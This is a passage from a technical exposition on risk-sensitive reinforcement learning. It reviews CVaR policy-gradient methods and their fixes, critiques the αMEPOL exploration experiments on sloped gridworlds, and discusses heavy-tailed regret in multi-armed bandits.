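With α = 0.05, β = 0.25, batches of N = 400 and a million updates, this probability is less than one in ten million. Larger batches reduce it further, because the estimated VaR is less likely to land above the flat region by chance.

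Greenberg and colleagues call the result "blindness to success", meaning that the agent may already be producing good trajectories that never enter the gradient. They demonstrate it in a maze where the agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short route passes a zone where a guard is present 20% of the time and, when present, deducts a random amount averaging 32 points. The expected deduction is 6.4 points, so the short route still has the better mean, but the long route has the better CVaR(0.05).

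The standard CVaR method did not learn the long route. At times, up to half of its trajectories took that route, but none of them were among the worst 5%. In most updates, all the worst trajectories wandered without reaching the guard or the target, so they all scored −32 and the gradient was zero. Starting from a policy trained for the mean did not help, because that policy had learned the short route.

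### Start with the mean and practise on bad conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. One is soft risk, which starts training at α = 1 and gradually lowers α to the target over the first 80% of updates. With a target of 0.05, α is about 0.53 after 40% of updates. The agent therefore learns from nearly all its trajectories early on, including the successful ones.

The other part makes bad conditions more common during training. For this, the designer has to control some of the environment's randomness, such as how often the guard appears and how much it charges. The algorithm identifies the conditions that produced the lowest returns, shifts its sampling towards them and repeats. This is a version of the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for simulating rare events. Each trajectory's weight includes the ratio of its conditions' original probability to their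 new probability, so that the gradient still reflects the original environment. Greenberg and colleagues limit this ratio to between 1/5 and 5 for stability and draw 20% of the trajectories from the original conditions in case the agent's weak points change.

In the maze, the agent needed both soft risk and harder training conditions to learn the long route. Soft risk alone exposed it to successful trajectories, but the agent settled on the short route because training for the mean favours that route. With harder conditions alone, it couldn't learn from its successes. With both, it could compare successful routes while guards were common and their penalties were large.

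The method also improved results in two other simulations:

- In a driving task at α = 0.01, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. The leading car braked hard in about 4% of trajectories. CeSoR had a 28% better CVaR than the baselines and avoided the rare accidents of the agent trained for the mean. The standard CVaR method did worse than that agent even on CVaR.
- In a task of allocating servers to user requests, CeSoR kept five servers running by default and added more when demand peaked. The standard CVaR method ran eight at all times, while the agent trained for the mean ran four by default and was slower to serve users at peak times.

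Designers can easily control conditions in a simulator, but often cannot elsewhere. For example, they can choose the hours at which a test car drives, but not when other drivers brake.

### Borrow from a risk-neutral policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, avoid the need for control. Their starting point is that caution often matters only in some states. A careful driver on an empty road behaves much like any other driver. They therefore write the policy as a mixture:

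π(a | s) = w(s) · π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) · πⁿ(a | s)

The policy πⁿ is trained for the mean, π′ is adjustable, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w, while πⁿ can learn from all the stored trajectories. Because πⁿ reaches good outcomes early, fewer trajectories fail in the same way, and the tail is less likely to be flat.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a small maze where the reward is -1 for each step and 10 for reaching the goal. One square on the short route adds random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 30. The standard CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the mixture learned the long, safe route. However, they gave the mixture the best risk-neutral policy in advance, which was a large advantage. The two routes differ mainly in the first move, and after training, w was high only near the start.

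In harder tasks, the mixture had to learn πⁿ during training, because inserting a neural network policy already trained for the mean often gave a poor result. Two of these tasks used simulated robots that could earn the same expected reward by moving in either direction, but the rewards on one side were noisy. Both robots stayed near their starting point under the standard CVaR method, whereas they moved away from the noise under the mixture. Luo and colleagues leave open what happens when a safe policy has to differ from the risk-neutral one almost everywhere.

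### Turn CVaR back into a mean

CVaR has another formula, which goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR(α) = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[(y − R)⁺] }

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best y is the VaR. For a fixed y, making the expected shortfall below y as small as possible is the same as making E[min(R, y)] as large as possible. So if one knew the right y, one could maximise CVaR by capping every return at y and training for the mean.

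Harry Mead and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name return capping. Luo and Delage (2026) describe the method and use it as a baseline in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. Return capping sets the cap at the VaR of the best possible CVaR policy, which is usually higher than the VaR of the policy in training. If the cap is 8, the ten scores from the earlier batch become 1, 3, 7 and seven 8s, with a mean of 6.7. After subtracting this mean, the three lowest scores become −5.7, −3.7 and +0.3, and each of the others becomes +1.3. Every trajectory now moves the policy, and the seven capped at 8 are reinforced equally, however far above 8 they scored.

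The agent can also receive the capped return step by step. If k_t is the running total of rewards at step t and y is the cap, the reward for that step becomes min(k_t, y) − min(k_{t−1}, y), so rewards stop counting once the total reaches the cap. But the cap depends on the best policy, which the agent is trying to find.

CVaR(α) is the average of VaR(u) over all levels u from 0 to α, so Luo and Delage combine the usual CVaR gradient with a gradient for VaR at a random level in that range. Both gradients optimize the same quantity, but the VaR gradient uses every trajectory.

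This is possible because VaR has a step-by-step recursion when the value function stores a separate number for each level:

q(s, α, a) = VaR(α) of [ r + γ · max q(s′, U, a′) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, U is a random level drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over next actions a′. Marthe and colleagues proved that backward recursion cannot optimise quantiles when it keeps a single number per state and action. In this recursion, the best action can differ from level to level, so the agent has to work out its current level from the rewards so far. After a large early reward, for instance, a worse outcome from then on is enough to reach the same total. Luo and Delage use the levels during training but learn a policy that depends only on the state, and they have no proof that this simplified version converges.

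They compared the methods on three tasks, with ten runs each. One was the maze with the noisy square. The other two were landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, where landing on the right or moving the pole to the right added noise with mean 0.

| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | Lander, α = 0.2 | Pole, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | No reasonable policy | Slow to reach high returns | Slow, but avoids the noise |
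| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than the CVaR gradient | Faster than the CVaR gradient |
| Return capping | High returns, but not always the safe route | High returns, but not reliably on the safe side | High returns, but often in the noisy region |
| Added quantile gradients | Safe route, learned quickly | Nearly always on the safe side, with the best CVaR | High returns while avoiding the noise |

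These tests put the CVaR policy gradient at a disadvantage because Luo and Delage updated each policy after only 20 trajectories. At α = 0.1, only two of these pass the filter, and at most one has any weight under Tamar and colleagues' estimate of the VaR. The method also failed in the same maze when Luo and colleagues used 50 trajectories, so small batches don't fully explain its failure. Return capping had no such disadvantage in the maze, where it received the correct cap in advance. Even so, its results might differ in its original form, which reuses older trajectories.

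### Learn values instead of gradients

The capped problem also suits Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and usually picks the best one. The agent has to choose actions based on both its state and its remaining budget, which is y minus the rewards so far. Together, these form the enlarged state that Marthe and colleagues mention as a workaround for CVaR.

In the simplest version, the only reward comes at the end and equals minus the shortfall below y. This reward is zero on most trajectories, so the agent has little to learn from. *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) instead learns two functions of the state, the remaining budget and the action. The first, g, is the probability that the trajectory will end in the tail. The second, f, is the expected future reward, with trajectories that end outside the tail counted as zero. Each immediate reward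 enters f multiplied by the next step's g, so the agent gets a learning signal at every step. With remaining budget y, the agent picks the action with the highest f − g · y, which is minus the expected shortfall.

To counter blindness to success, Kim and Min also vary the starting budget at random during training. The agent then sometimes acts boldly and sometimes cautiously. They compared the learned policies at α = 0.1 with the best possible CVaR and with a policy trained for the mean:

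| Task | Trained for the mean | Kim and Min's method | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid with obstacles | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

Varying the budget reduces blindness to success but does not remove it. The method closed about 90% of the gap in the tree, but only about half in the grid, where the agent's moves went astray 30% of the time. There, the agent also needed a warm start from data collected by a risk-neutral policy. Without it, the agent failed to find the safe route even with random budgets.

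### Caution at every step is a different goal

Always choosing the action whose future return has the highest CVaR can reduce the CVaR of the whole return. In the earlier coin-flip example, the certain 3 has the higher CVaR(0.2) once the coin has landed tails, but the lottery of 10 or 2 gives the higher CVaR(0.2) when measured from the start. This reversal is called time inconsistency.

The lottery is better than the certain 3 because returns are capped at the VaR of the best plan, which is 10 in this example. The certain 3 falls short of the cap by 7, while the lottery falls short by 8 on a fifth of trajectories, or 1.6 on average. Far below the cap, every extra point counts equally, so the agent should care about the mean. Near the cap, a gain adds little, but a loss still lowers the capped return. Moghimi and Ku (2025) accordingly note in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral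 Risk Measures* that an agent trained on the whole return becomes more cautious after a run of good luck.

They distinguish the CVaR of the whole return, which they call static, from a dynamic version that applies a risk measure ρ inside itself at every step:

ρ(R₀ + γ · ρ(R₁ + γ · ρ(R₂ + …)))

The two versions can give very different values. Suppose each of ten steps independently gives a reward of 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The mean return is 8, and the worst fifth of trajectories average about 6.2. The dynamic version at α = 0.2 takes the worst fifth of outcomes at each step, where the reward is always 0, so its total is 0. Only about one trajectory in ten million has a return that low. A policy chosen with the dynamic version can therefore be far more cautious than you would expect from its α.

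Choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step does not reliably achieve the dynamic goal either. Luo and colleagues report that Lim and Malik found counterexamples in which this method converges to neither the best static policy nor the best dynamic one.

In practice, a per-step method may lower the average return instead of worsening the tail. Moghimi and Ku compared their method with a per-step method in a simulated market where the price tends to return to its long-run average. At α = 0.2, the two had similar CVaR, but their method earned more on average. The per-step method also used a different underlying learning algorithm, which may explain some of the gap.

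The exponential utilities mentioned earlier do not have this problem. In *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) use one, called the entropic risk measure, for undiscounted tasks that end at a random time. They prove that a form of Q-learning finds the best policy without tracking past rewards. But if the agent is too risk-averse, the measure can be minus infinity even when the mean is finite, because it gives so much weight to very long trajectories with large losses.

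### Learn the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full range of possible returns after each action, not just their mean. Moghimi and Ku use a common approach that stores a list of quantiles for each state and action. After each step, it compares these quantiles with the reward just received plus the discounted quantiles at the next state.

The update for the 10% quantile pushes the estimate down with strength 0.9 when the observed value is lower and up with strength 0.1 when it is higher. The pushes balance when 10% of observed values are below the estimate. Every trajectory therefore helps estimate every quantile, including the lowest ones, whose average is CVaR.

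Even with a good estimate of the distribution, a method needs a rule for choosing actions. Many distributional methods choose by CVaR at each step and so inherit its inconsistency. Moghimi and Ku instead alternate between using the estimated distribution at the start of the trajectory to assign a score to each final return, and training the policy to maximise the mean score while keeping track of the rewards and discounting so far. For CVaR, the score is the return capped at the current estimate of the VaR. They prove that no round lowers the objective.

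Their method also covers spectral risk measures, which average all the quantiles with weights that never increase from the worst to the best. CVaR gives equal weight to the worst share α and none to the rest. Adding some weight on the mean counters blindness to success by making high returns count again, but it also makes the goal less cautious. With half the weight on the mean and half on CVaR(0.2), policy A scores 5.2 and policy B scores 8.2. The policy whose return is either 8.1 or 100 would score far higher than both.

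Results for distributional methods are mixed. Luo and colleagues tested one method that chooses actions by CVaR at each step and another, by Lim and Malik, that tracks past rewards. Neither learned a reasonable policy in the lander task at α = 0.1, and both generally did poorly on three simulated robots. Greenberg and colleagues also found that distributional methods can have the same limitations as the CVaR policy gradient.

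### An entropy bonus is no substitute

Many training methods add an entropy bonus to the reward, either for choosing actions unpredictably or for spreading visits over many states. Ashlag and colleagues prove that this bonus can hurt risk-averse performance by an arbitrarily large amount, even though varied behaviour can help an agent cope with surprises.

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.1, and a risky action leads with equal probability to one of two final states, one with a reward of L and the other −L. The policy that maximizes the mean reward always takes the safe action, so its CVaR(0.2) is 0.1. If the entropy of the action choice is added to the mean with a weight of 1, the best policy takes the risky action 47.5% of the time and scores −L on about 24% of trajectories. If the bonus is the entropy of the final state instead, the share is about 32%. Both shares exceed 20%, so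 CVaR(0.2) is −L in both cases. Increasing L lowers CVaR(0.2) without limit, but it doesn't change any policy's mean or entropy, so the best policy stays the same.

Ashlag and colleagues build their result on a more general one about changes to the environment's transition probabilities. They show that no bonus based only on the policy and the original transition probabilities can always make up the difference between the expected return and the worst case under such changes. For example, if all rewards are zero, the worst case is also zero, so the bonus would have to be zero for every policy. This result is relevant to CVaR because, as Greenberg and colleagues note, maximising CVaR is equivalent to maximising the mean against a certain set of worst-case changes.

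The bonus does protect against some changes to the task. Ashlag and colleagues prove that rewarding an even spread of visits is equivalent to preparing for the worst case over a particular set of changes to the rewards, and in their experiments the bonus helped agents get around new obstacles. But a low CVaR can also come from bad luck in a task that has not changed, which these results don't address.

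## The sloped-gridworld comparison

In a 2022 AAAI paper, Mutti and colleagues combined the entropy score for exploration with CVaR training. They wanted an agent to learn, without any rewards, how to explore every environment in a class, so that it could later learn tasks there quickly. Their main experiment compares a risk-neutral algorithm, MEPOL, with a percentile-sensitive version, αMEPOL. The two algorithms reached almost the same mean entropy but had very different spreads.

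### One policy for two slopes

The environment is a square map, 2 units wide, with four rooms connected by narrow hallways. The agent starts in the top-right corner. At each step it observes its position and moves up to 0.2 units along each axis, so it needs about ten steps to cross the map. The upper half has a slope that pushes the agent by about 0.1 units per step. In 80% of draws the slope faces south and helps the agent reach the two bottom rooms. In the other 20% it faces north and pushes the agent back towards the top.

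At full effort, the agent moves down by about 0.3 units per step on the easy slope and 0.1 on the hard one. Even on the hard slope, it can cross the upper half in about ten of a trajectory's 400 steps. The difficulty comes early in training, when the agent moves almost at random. Its own moves up and down roughly cancel, so the easy slope carries it to new rooms while the hard slope keeps pushing it against the top wall.

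The agent cannot observe which slope it is on. Its policy is a neural network that takes a position and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws its move. The agent must therefore behave the same way at any position on both slopes, even where the best moves differ.

Mutti and colleagues chose this class because it is unbalanced, but they limited the slope to part of the map. When the slope covered the whole map, αMEPOL had an even larger advantage but struggled to reach the bottom with a reasonable amount of data. The training settings also favoured MEPOL, because most came from earlier work that had tuned them for it. Each algorithm was trained ten times, with 150 epochs of 200 trajectories, or 12 million steps, per run.

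### The αMEPOL loop

One epoch of αMEPOL goes as follows:

1. Draw a slope and run five trajectories on it with the current policy. Repeat until there are 40 groups of five.
2. Estimate the entropy of the states in each group from the distances between them.
3. Sort the groups and keep the lowest share α. At α = 0.2, this leaves eight groups.
4. Change the policy using a version of the CVaR gradient on those groups.
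5. Reweight the same trajectories to reflect the new policy and go back to step 2. When the new policy differs too much from the one that collected the data, start a new epoch.

MEPOL, as Mutti and colleagues ran it here, follows the same loop but learns from all 40 groups. (One could also read their pseudocode as 200 groups of five. An earlier version of the work, Mancassola (2021), in *Learning to Explore Multiple Environments via Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gives 80,000 steps per epoch, which matches 200 trajectories of 400 steps.)

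Training uses groups of five trajectories, so it differs from the stated objective, which is the CVaR of single-trajectory entropy. Mutti and colleagues group trajectories because one trajectory has too few states for a reliable entropy estimate. But pooling five trajectories rewards variety between them and can hide one bad trajectory among four good ones. The effect of a hard slope still shows, because all five trajectories run on the same slope.

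### Why αMEPOL drops the VaR, and what that costs

The correct CVaR gradient weights each trajectory in the tail by its score minus the VaR, H − ν, but αMEPOL uses H alone. Mutti and colleagues leave ν out of the weight because an estimate of it from a small batch is noisy, and errors in the entropy estimates make it noisier. The noise does little harm when ν only decides which groups to keep, but subtracting ν puts the same error into the weight of every remaining group.

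Dropping ν adds this bias to the gradient:

ν · E[∇log P(τ) | H ≤ ν]

The size of the bias is at most U·|ν|, where U is the maximum size of ∇log P(τ). The paper's bound is smaller by a factor of α because its proof omits the 1/α in the estimator. At α = 1 the bias is zero, so only αMEPOL has this problem.

As in Tamar and colleagues' example, leaving out ν can reverse the direction of the gradient. When the score is entropy, the omission also makes the update depend on the units of length. Suppose a group in the tail scores −0.7. The weight is negative, so the update makes those trajectories less likely. Measuring the same map in units a tenth as long raises every score by 2 log 10, or about 4.6. The group then scores 3.9, and the formula as printed makes the same trajectories more likely. H − ν would not change, because ν rises by the same amount.

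Mutti and colleagues derive the number of samples below which the error from estimating ν exceeds their bound on the bias from omitting it. They cannot calculate this number for the gridworld because it depends on the unknown distribution of scores, but they did test both versions there, with four runs each at α = 0.35. The final scores were essentially the same, and the gradients varied slightly less without ν. Omitting ν therefore seems harmless on this map, but this is weak evidence for omitting it where scores are on a different scale.

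### Equal means, unequal slopes

MEPOL and αMEPOL had very similar mean entropies when the slopes were drawn 80/20. Measured on each slope separately, MEPOL came close to the best score for the easy slope but did badly on the hard one, while αMEPOL scored about the same on both.

The means are equal and the easy slope has four times the weight of the hard one in the average, so αMEPOL's gain on the hard slope must have been about four times its loss on the easy slope.

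Mutti and colleagues also plotted the scores of 200 trajectories for each algorithm, with the slopes in the same 80/20 proportions. MEPOL's histogram has a long lower tail, while αMEPOL's scores cluster around the mean. The researchers called MEPOL's distribution "heavy-tailed" in the loose sense. They didn't fit a tail index, which would measure how fast the probability of extreme scores shrinks, and a mixture of two ordinary distributions, with a fifth of the trajectories in the lower one, would look much the same. A strictly heavy tail is possible in principle because entropy has no lower limit. On a map of area 4, it can't exceed log 4, or about 1.39, but it keeps falling as the visited states bunch together. About 40 of the 200 trajectories would have been on the hard slope, which is far too few to show whether the tail is strictly heavy.

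They also conclude that a cautious choice of α can bring about "a good exploration outcome for every trajectory". The histogram cannot support that, because even a sample of 200 with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%. It does support the weaker claim that the large group of poor trajectories seen with MEPOL mostly disappears with αMEPOL.

### Where the lower tail comes from

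A trajectory can score badly because it ran on the hard slope or because it went worse than usual for its slope. The law of total variance separates the two. If M is the environment, then

Var(H) = E[Var(H | M)] + Var(E[H | M])

The first term, the within-environment part, is the average variance among trajectories on the same slope. The second, the between-environment part, is the variance of the slopes' means. With two environments, one of which has probability p, the between-environment part is p(1 − p) times the squared gap between their means. Here p(1 − p) is 0.16.

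The table applies this to two made-up policies. Policy C is good on the easy slope and bad on the hard one, like MEPOL. Policy D does equally well on both, like αMEPOL. Scores on each slope are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2.

| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on the easy slope | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean on the hard slope | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Overall mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Within-environment variance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
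| Between-environment variance | 0.36 | 0 |
| Overall standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Mean of the worst fifth | −0.7 | 0.22 |

For policy C, 90% of the variance comes from the difference between the slopes, and the worst fifth of trajectories are the ones on the hard slope. The 80/20 split between easy and hard slopes explains why the histogram has a long lower tail. The hard slope's mean is 1.2 below the overall mean, while the easy slope's is only 0.3 above it. If the hard slope came up 80% of the time instead, the overall mean would be −0.4, and the histogram would have a long upper tail of trajectories on the easy slope.

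The real results fit this account. MEPOL's mean scores on the two slopes were far apart and αMEPOL's were close together, so αMEPOL must have removed most of the variance between slopes. Mutti and colleagues report the mean for each slope but not the variance, so how much of MEPOL's variance lay within each slope is unknown. Their confidence intervals don't show this either, because they describe how much the mean varied over ten training runs.

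αMEPOL is also better suited to reducing the between part. Pooling five trajectories from one slope smooths out much of the luck of any single trajectory but leaves the effect of the slope intact. If bad trajectories were scattered at random over both slopes, most groups would contain similar numbers of them, and sorting the groups would do much less to find them.

Mutti and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a policy's entropy can differ between environments. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's average state visits in any two environments. This distance is 0 when the visits are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. If every state gets at least a share σ of the visits, then the gap in entropy is at most

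D²/σ + D · log(1/σ)

So a policy that spreads its visits in much the same way in every environment cannot have a large gap. To estimate D from the environments' rules, they bound it by the number of steps times the average difference in where a single step leads. That bound is useless here because D is never more than 1, and the two slopes push in opposite directions, so the bound exceeds 1 within a few steps.

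### Changing α

Mutti and colleagues also trained αMEPOL at α = 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.5 and 1. The lower the α, the better the agent explored the hard slope and the worse it explored the easy one. This is because, on average, eight of the 40 groups are on the hard slope, and these tend to score lowest early in training.

| α | Groups kept | Share on the hard slope, if those score lowest |
|---|---|---|
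| 0.15 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.35 | 14 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40% |
| 1 | 40 | 20% |

As the agent improves on the hard slope, some of that slope's groups rise out of the tail and groups from the easy slope replace them. The easy slope then has more influence on the update, which stops the agent from neglecting that slope. This would explain why αMEPOL ended up with similar scores on both.

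In their main comparisons, Mutti and colleagues set α to the probability of the hardest environment. For the two slopes this is 0.2, so the eight groups kept are at first almost exactly those on the hard slope. They say they chose α this way for consistency, and that it should reflect how much risk the user accepts instead of being tuned for the best result. The steady trend across α suggests that the benefit does not depend on α exactly matching that probability. Mancassola's earlier version used α = 0.35 on the same map, with four runs.

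Still, a designer may not know enough to make this match. Suppose the hard slope came up in only 2% of draws and α stayed at 0.2. Then 45% of epochs would contain no group from the hard slope, and in the rest, usually only one or two of the eight groups kept would come from it. The agent would spend most of its training on the less successful trajectories from the easy slope.

### From exploration to finding goals

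Mutti and colleagues also tested whether better exploration helped the agent learn tasks. They placed a goal at random on the map, with a reward of 1 for reaching the area around it and 0 otherwise. They then trained the agent to reach the goal with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard policy gradient method, starting from the αMEPOL policy, the MEPOL policy or a random one. They repeated this for 50 goals on each slope.

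On the easy slope, both trained policies were good starting points for later tasks. On the hard slope, only the αMEPOL policy was, and the MEPOL policy was not significantly better than a random one. This matters more than the entropy scores, because the agent had seen the hard slope throughout its MEPOL training but learned almost nothing useful there. αMEPOL's lower entropy on the easy slope did not noticeably hurt it on later tasks.

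These results are averages over 50 goals. A goal in the top-right room is easy to find on either slope, but one in a bottom room is much harder to find on the hard slope. A middling average could therefore come from near-certain success at some goals and near-certain failure at others.

### Ten grids, a robot and a visual maze

Three more tests used larger or more complicated environments. In each, α again equalled the probability of the hardest environment.

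| Class of environments | Hard environment | Mean entropy | Entropy in the hard environment | Later tasks in the hard environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slopes | North slope, 20% | About equal | αMEPOL higher | αMEPOL better |
| Ten grids | North slope, 10% | MEPOL slightly higher | αMEPOL much higher | αMEPOL better |
| Ant | Narrow stairs up, 20% | αMEPOL slightly higher | αMEPOL slightly higher | αMEPOL better |
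| MiniGrid | Door and reversed controls, 20% | Not reported | Not reported | αMEPOL better |

The ten grids have different walls and slopes, and each comes up equally often. This is the only test in which protecting the worst case visibly lowered the mean, though only slightly. This is to be expected, because nine of the ten grids are easier than the hard one and the mean weights all ten equally.

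The Ant is a simulated four-legged robot that must explore either a wide staircase going down or a narrow one going up. αMEPOL had slightly higher entropy than MEPOL on both staircases, so its mean was also higher. Mutti and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it to the peculiar structure of the environments. Since MEPOL trains for the mean, a higher mean under αMEPOL implies that MEPOL had not found the best policy for its own objective. Practice on the hard staircase apparently also helped the robot on the easy one.

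The Ant test is weaker evidence of scalability than its 29-dimensional state suggests. The policy observes all 29 numbers, but the entropy covers only the two horizontal coordinates of the robot's torso, so the test avoids the estimator's severe bias in high dimensions. On eight later tasks, each rewarding a climb to a certain step, the agent barely learned anything when starting from the MEPOL policy or a random one. It did better starting from the αMEPOL policy but still found it hard to reach the maximum return.

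In the MiniGrid test, the agent sees a small image of its surroundings. The easy maze is large with a few walls, while the hard one is smaller, has a closed door at the end of a narrow hallway and reverses the agent's movements. On 13 later tasks, starting from αMEPOL was slightly worse than starting from MEPOL in the easy maze and significantly better in the hard one. Mutti and colleagues limited how much easy-maze data MEPOL could use so that both algorithms learned from the same number of samples. This isolates the effect of choosing the worst groups, but it also handicaps MEPOL, which would normally learn from more data.

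Mutti and colleagues also compared αMEPOL with MAML, a method that trains a policy to adapt to a new task after very few updates. αMEPOL gave a clearly better starting point for learning over 100 updates on the two slopes and the ten grids, even when MAML had access to the rewards during training. The comparison did not include MEPOL, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from percentile-sensitive training and how much from training for entropy in general.

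### When risk-neutral training did as well

Mutti and colleagues give two counterexamples in which αMEPOL had no advantage. One uses two gridworlds, again drawn with probabilities of 80% and 20%, that differ in the shape of the area the agent can cross. They trained αMEPOL at α = 0.35 and ran each algorithm four times. The two algorithms did equally well in each gridworld.

The other experiment uses two MiniGrid tasks, Unlock and ObstructedMaze, which look very different to a person. MEPOL did as well as αMEPOL, even when judged by CVaR(0.2), because the same behaviour explores both mazes well. Different environments cause a conflict only if a policy that explores one of them well explores another badly. Otherwise the variance between environments is already small, and αMEPOL has little to remove.

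They suggest that αMEPOL's advantage should extend to any class of environments that differ in difficulty or in how often they come up. The two gridworlds are a counterexample to the claim about frequency, because they came up 80% and 20% of the time and αMEPOL still did no better. Unequal probabilities matter only when the environments also differ in difficulty for the policy that the agent learns.

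### Giving the agent a memory

Even on the two slopes, memory is an alternative to caution. The agent faces a trade-off partly because it doesn't know which slope it is on, and after a few moves it could work this out from how its position has changed. In *Unsupervised Pre-Training for Reinforcement Learning via Recursive History Encoders*, Maldini gave the agent a memory of its earlier positions. At each step, a small neural network combines the current position with a summary of the earlier ones, and the policy chooses its move from the updated summary. The algorithm, HMEPOL, trains this policy to maximize mean entropy, with no special weight on bad trajectories.

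Over eight runs, HMEPOL beat αMEPOL on the hard slope and on the overall mean. (The text gives αMEPOL's α as 0.2, but the chart is labelled 0.1.) On the ten grids, HMEPOL also had a higher mean and a higher score in the worst environment. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because HMEPOL also has an extra network. However, a second experiment shows how memory helps.

In that experiment, the wind is equally likely to blow clockwise or anticlockwise around the map. When it is strong, the agent can enter a corridor from only one end. Maldini found that after picking the wrong end, the memoryless agent kept moving around there, while the agent with a memory went to the other end. The agent with a memory also had a better start on later tasks. With the anticlockwise wind, it took fewer than 10 epochs to reach the average return that the memoryless agent reached in 50.

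Maldini, Mutti and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Policies for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments*, ask whether a single policy can be optimal in every environment. Memory brings a policy closer to this, although the agent still has to spend some steps identifying which environment it is in. When it can do that in a few steps, much of the variance between environments comes from missing information, and supplying it can improve the worst case without lowering the mean. Percentile-sensitive training is more useful when the agent cannot identify a bad environment in time, or cannot do well there even after identifying it.

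### The 2024 follow-up

Dewan, LaLena and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity & Entropy Driven Unsupervised RL in Multiple Environments*, tried to improve αMEPOL with five changes:

- **Random selection:** instead of keeping the lowest share α, the algorithm draws trajectories at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−H), so low scores are likelier but not certain to count.
- **Changing α:** of several schedules, the best lowered α gradually during training, much like Greenberg and colleagues' soft risk.
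- **Larger policy changes:** the algorithm may move further from the policy that collected the data before it needs new trajectories. The limit on the estimated difference rises from 15 to 100.
- **Curiosity:** a second network predicts the next state, and the agent earns a bonus where the prediction is wrong.
- **Selection by curiosity:** the algorithm learns from the trajectories with the highest curiosity scores instead of the lowest entropy.

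On the two slopes, only combining curiosity with larger policy changes produced a higher mean entropy than αMEPOL. Random selection and selection by curiosity made little difference. Lowering α improved coverage on maps of the agent's visits but did not significantly increase entropy, although the paper's abstract reports a significant improvement from lowering it.

With policy C's scores, trajectories on the easy slope would still make up nearly half of the random selection. Each trajectory on the hard slope is exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times as likely to be chosen as one on the easy slope, but there are four times as many on the easy slope. Dewan and colleagues suspect that they had too few trajectories for the method to find a useful variety of easy ones.

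In later tasks on the slopes, their best policy did better than αMEPOL on three of five goals and worse on the other two. They used the same random seed for every method so that the goals would match, but with only five goals and one seed, the differences could easily be due to chance. The results were clearer on the Ant, where the policy trained with curiosity, a falling α and larger policy changes had the highest entropy and did best over eight increasingly distant finishing lines. Because this policy combines three changes, its success does not show how much the falling α contributed.

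The entropy comparisons for both the slopes and the Ant use the mean over all trajectories. A higher mean could come entirely from better exploration of the easy environment, so it cannot show whether the changes helped the worst trajectories, which αMEPOL was meant to improve.

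## How early bad luck in exploration produces heavy-tailed regret

On the sloped map, much of the spread in scores came from differences between environments. An agent that learns as it goes can also have very good and very bad runs in one fixed environment, because its early luck affects which data it collects later.

The simplest setting for studying this is the multi-armed bandit. An agent has K options, called arms, and in each of T rounds it pulls one arm and receives a random reward. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, which the agent does not know. There is only one state, so a trajectory is just the sequence of pulls and rewards from the first round to the last, the horizon T. Its score is the regret, where lower is better:

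R(T) = Σ N_i(T) · Δ_i

Here N_i(T) is the number of times the agent pulled arm i, and Δ_i is the gap between the best arm's mean reward and arm i's. Regret depends only on these gaps and the number of pulls, so a lucky or unlucky reward changes it only if it changes which arms the agent pulls later.

Suppose two arms have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and means 0.5 and 0. A rule pulls each arm 32 times, then commits to the one with the higher average until round 10,000. The difference between the two averages has mean 0.5 and standard deviation √(2/32) = 0.25, so the worse arm has the higher average only if the difference falls more than two standard deviations below its mean.

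| The agent commits to | Share of runs | Pulls of the worse arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better arm | 97.7% | 32 | 16 |
| The worse arm | 2.3% | 9,968 | 4,984 |

The mean regret is about 129, and no run comes near it. The worst 5% of runs average about 2,280.

More exploration lowers the mean regret up to a point. With 72 pulls of each arm, the agent makes the wrong choice in only about one run in 740, and the mean regret falls to about 43, which is about as low as this type of rule can get. Beyond that, one more pull of each arm adds 0.5 to the regret of almost every run. A wrong choice adds about 4,900, so the extra pulls lower the mean only if they reduce the chance of a wrong choice by more than about one in 10,000. A designer who cares only about the mean therefore stops at 72 pulls, even though runs with a wrong choice still end with a regret of 4,964.

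This rule is only an illustration. Better algorithms never commit permanently, so they can recover from a bad start. But the same trade-off applies to them, and minimising their mean regret leaves a similar problem.

### The lowest possible mean regret

In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on how often an algorithm must pull each worse arm. It applies to any consistent algorithm, meaning one whose mean regret grows more slowly than any power of T whatever the arms are. (This excludes rules such as always pulling the first arm, which is perfect if that arm happens to be the best.) For large T, the expected number of pulls of arm i is at least about

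log T / d(μ_i, μ*)

where μ_i is the arm's mean, μ* is the best mean, and d is the KL divergence between the reward distributions with those means. For normal rewards with standard deviation 1, d is half the squared gap. In the example, that gives 9.2/0.125, or about 74 pulls of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds and a regret of about 37.

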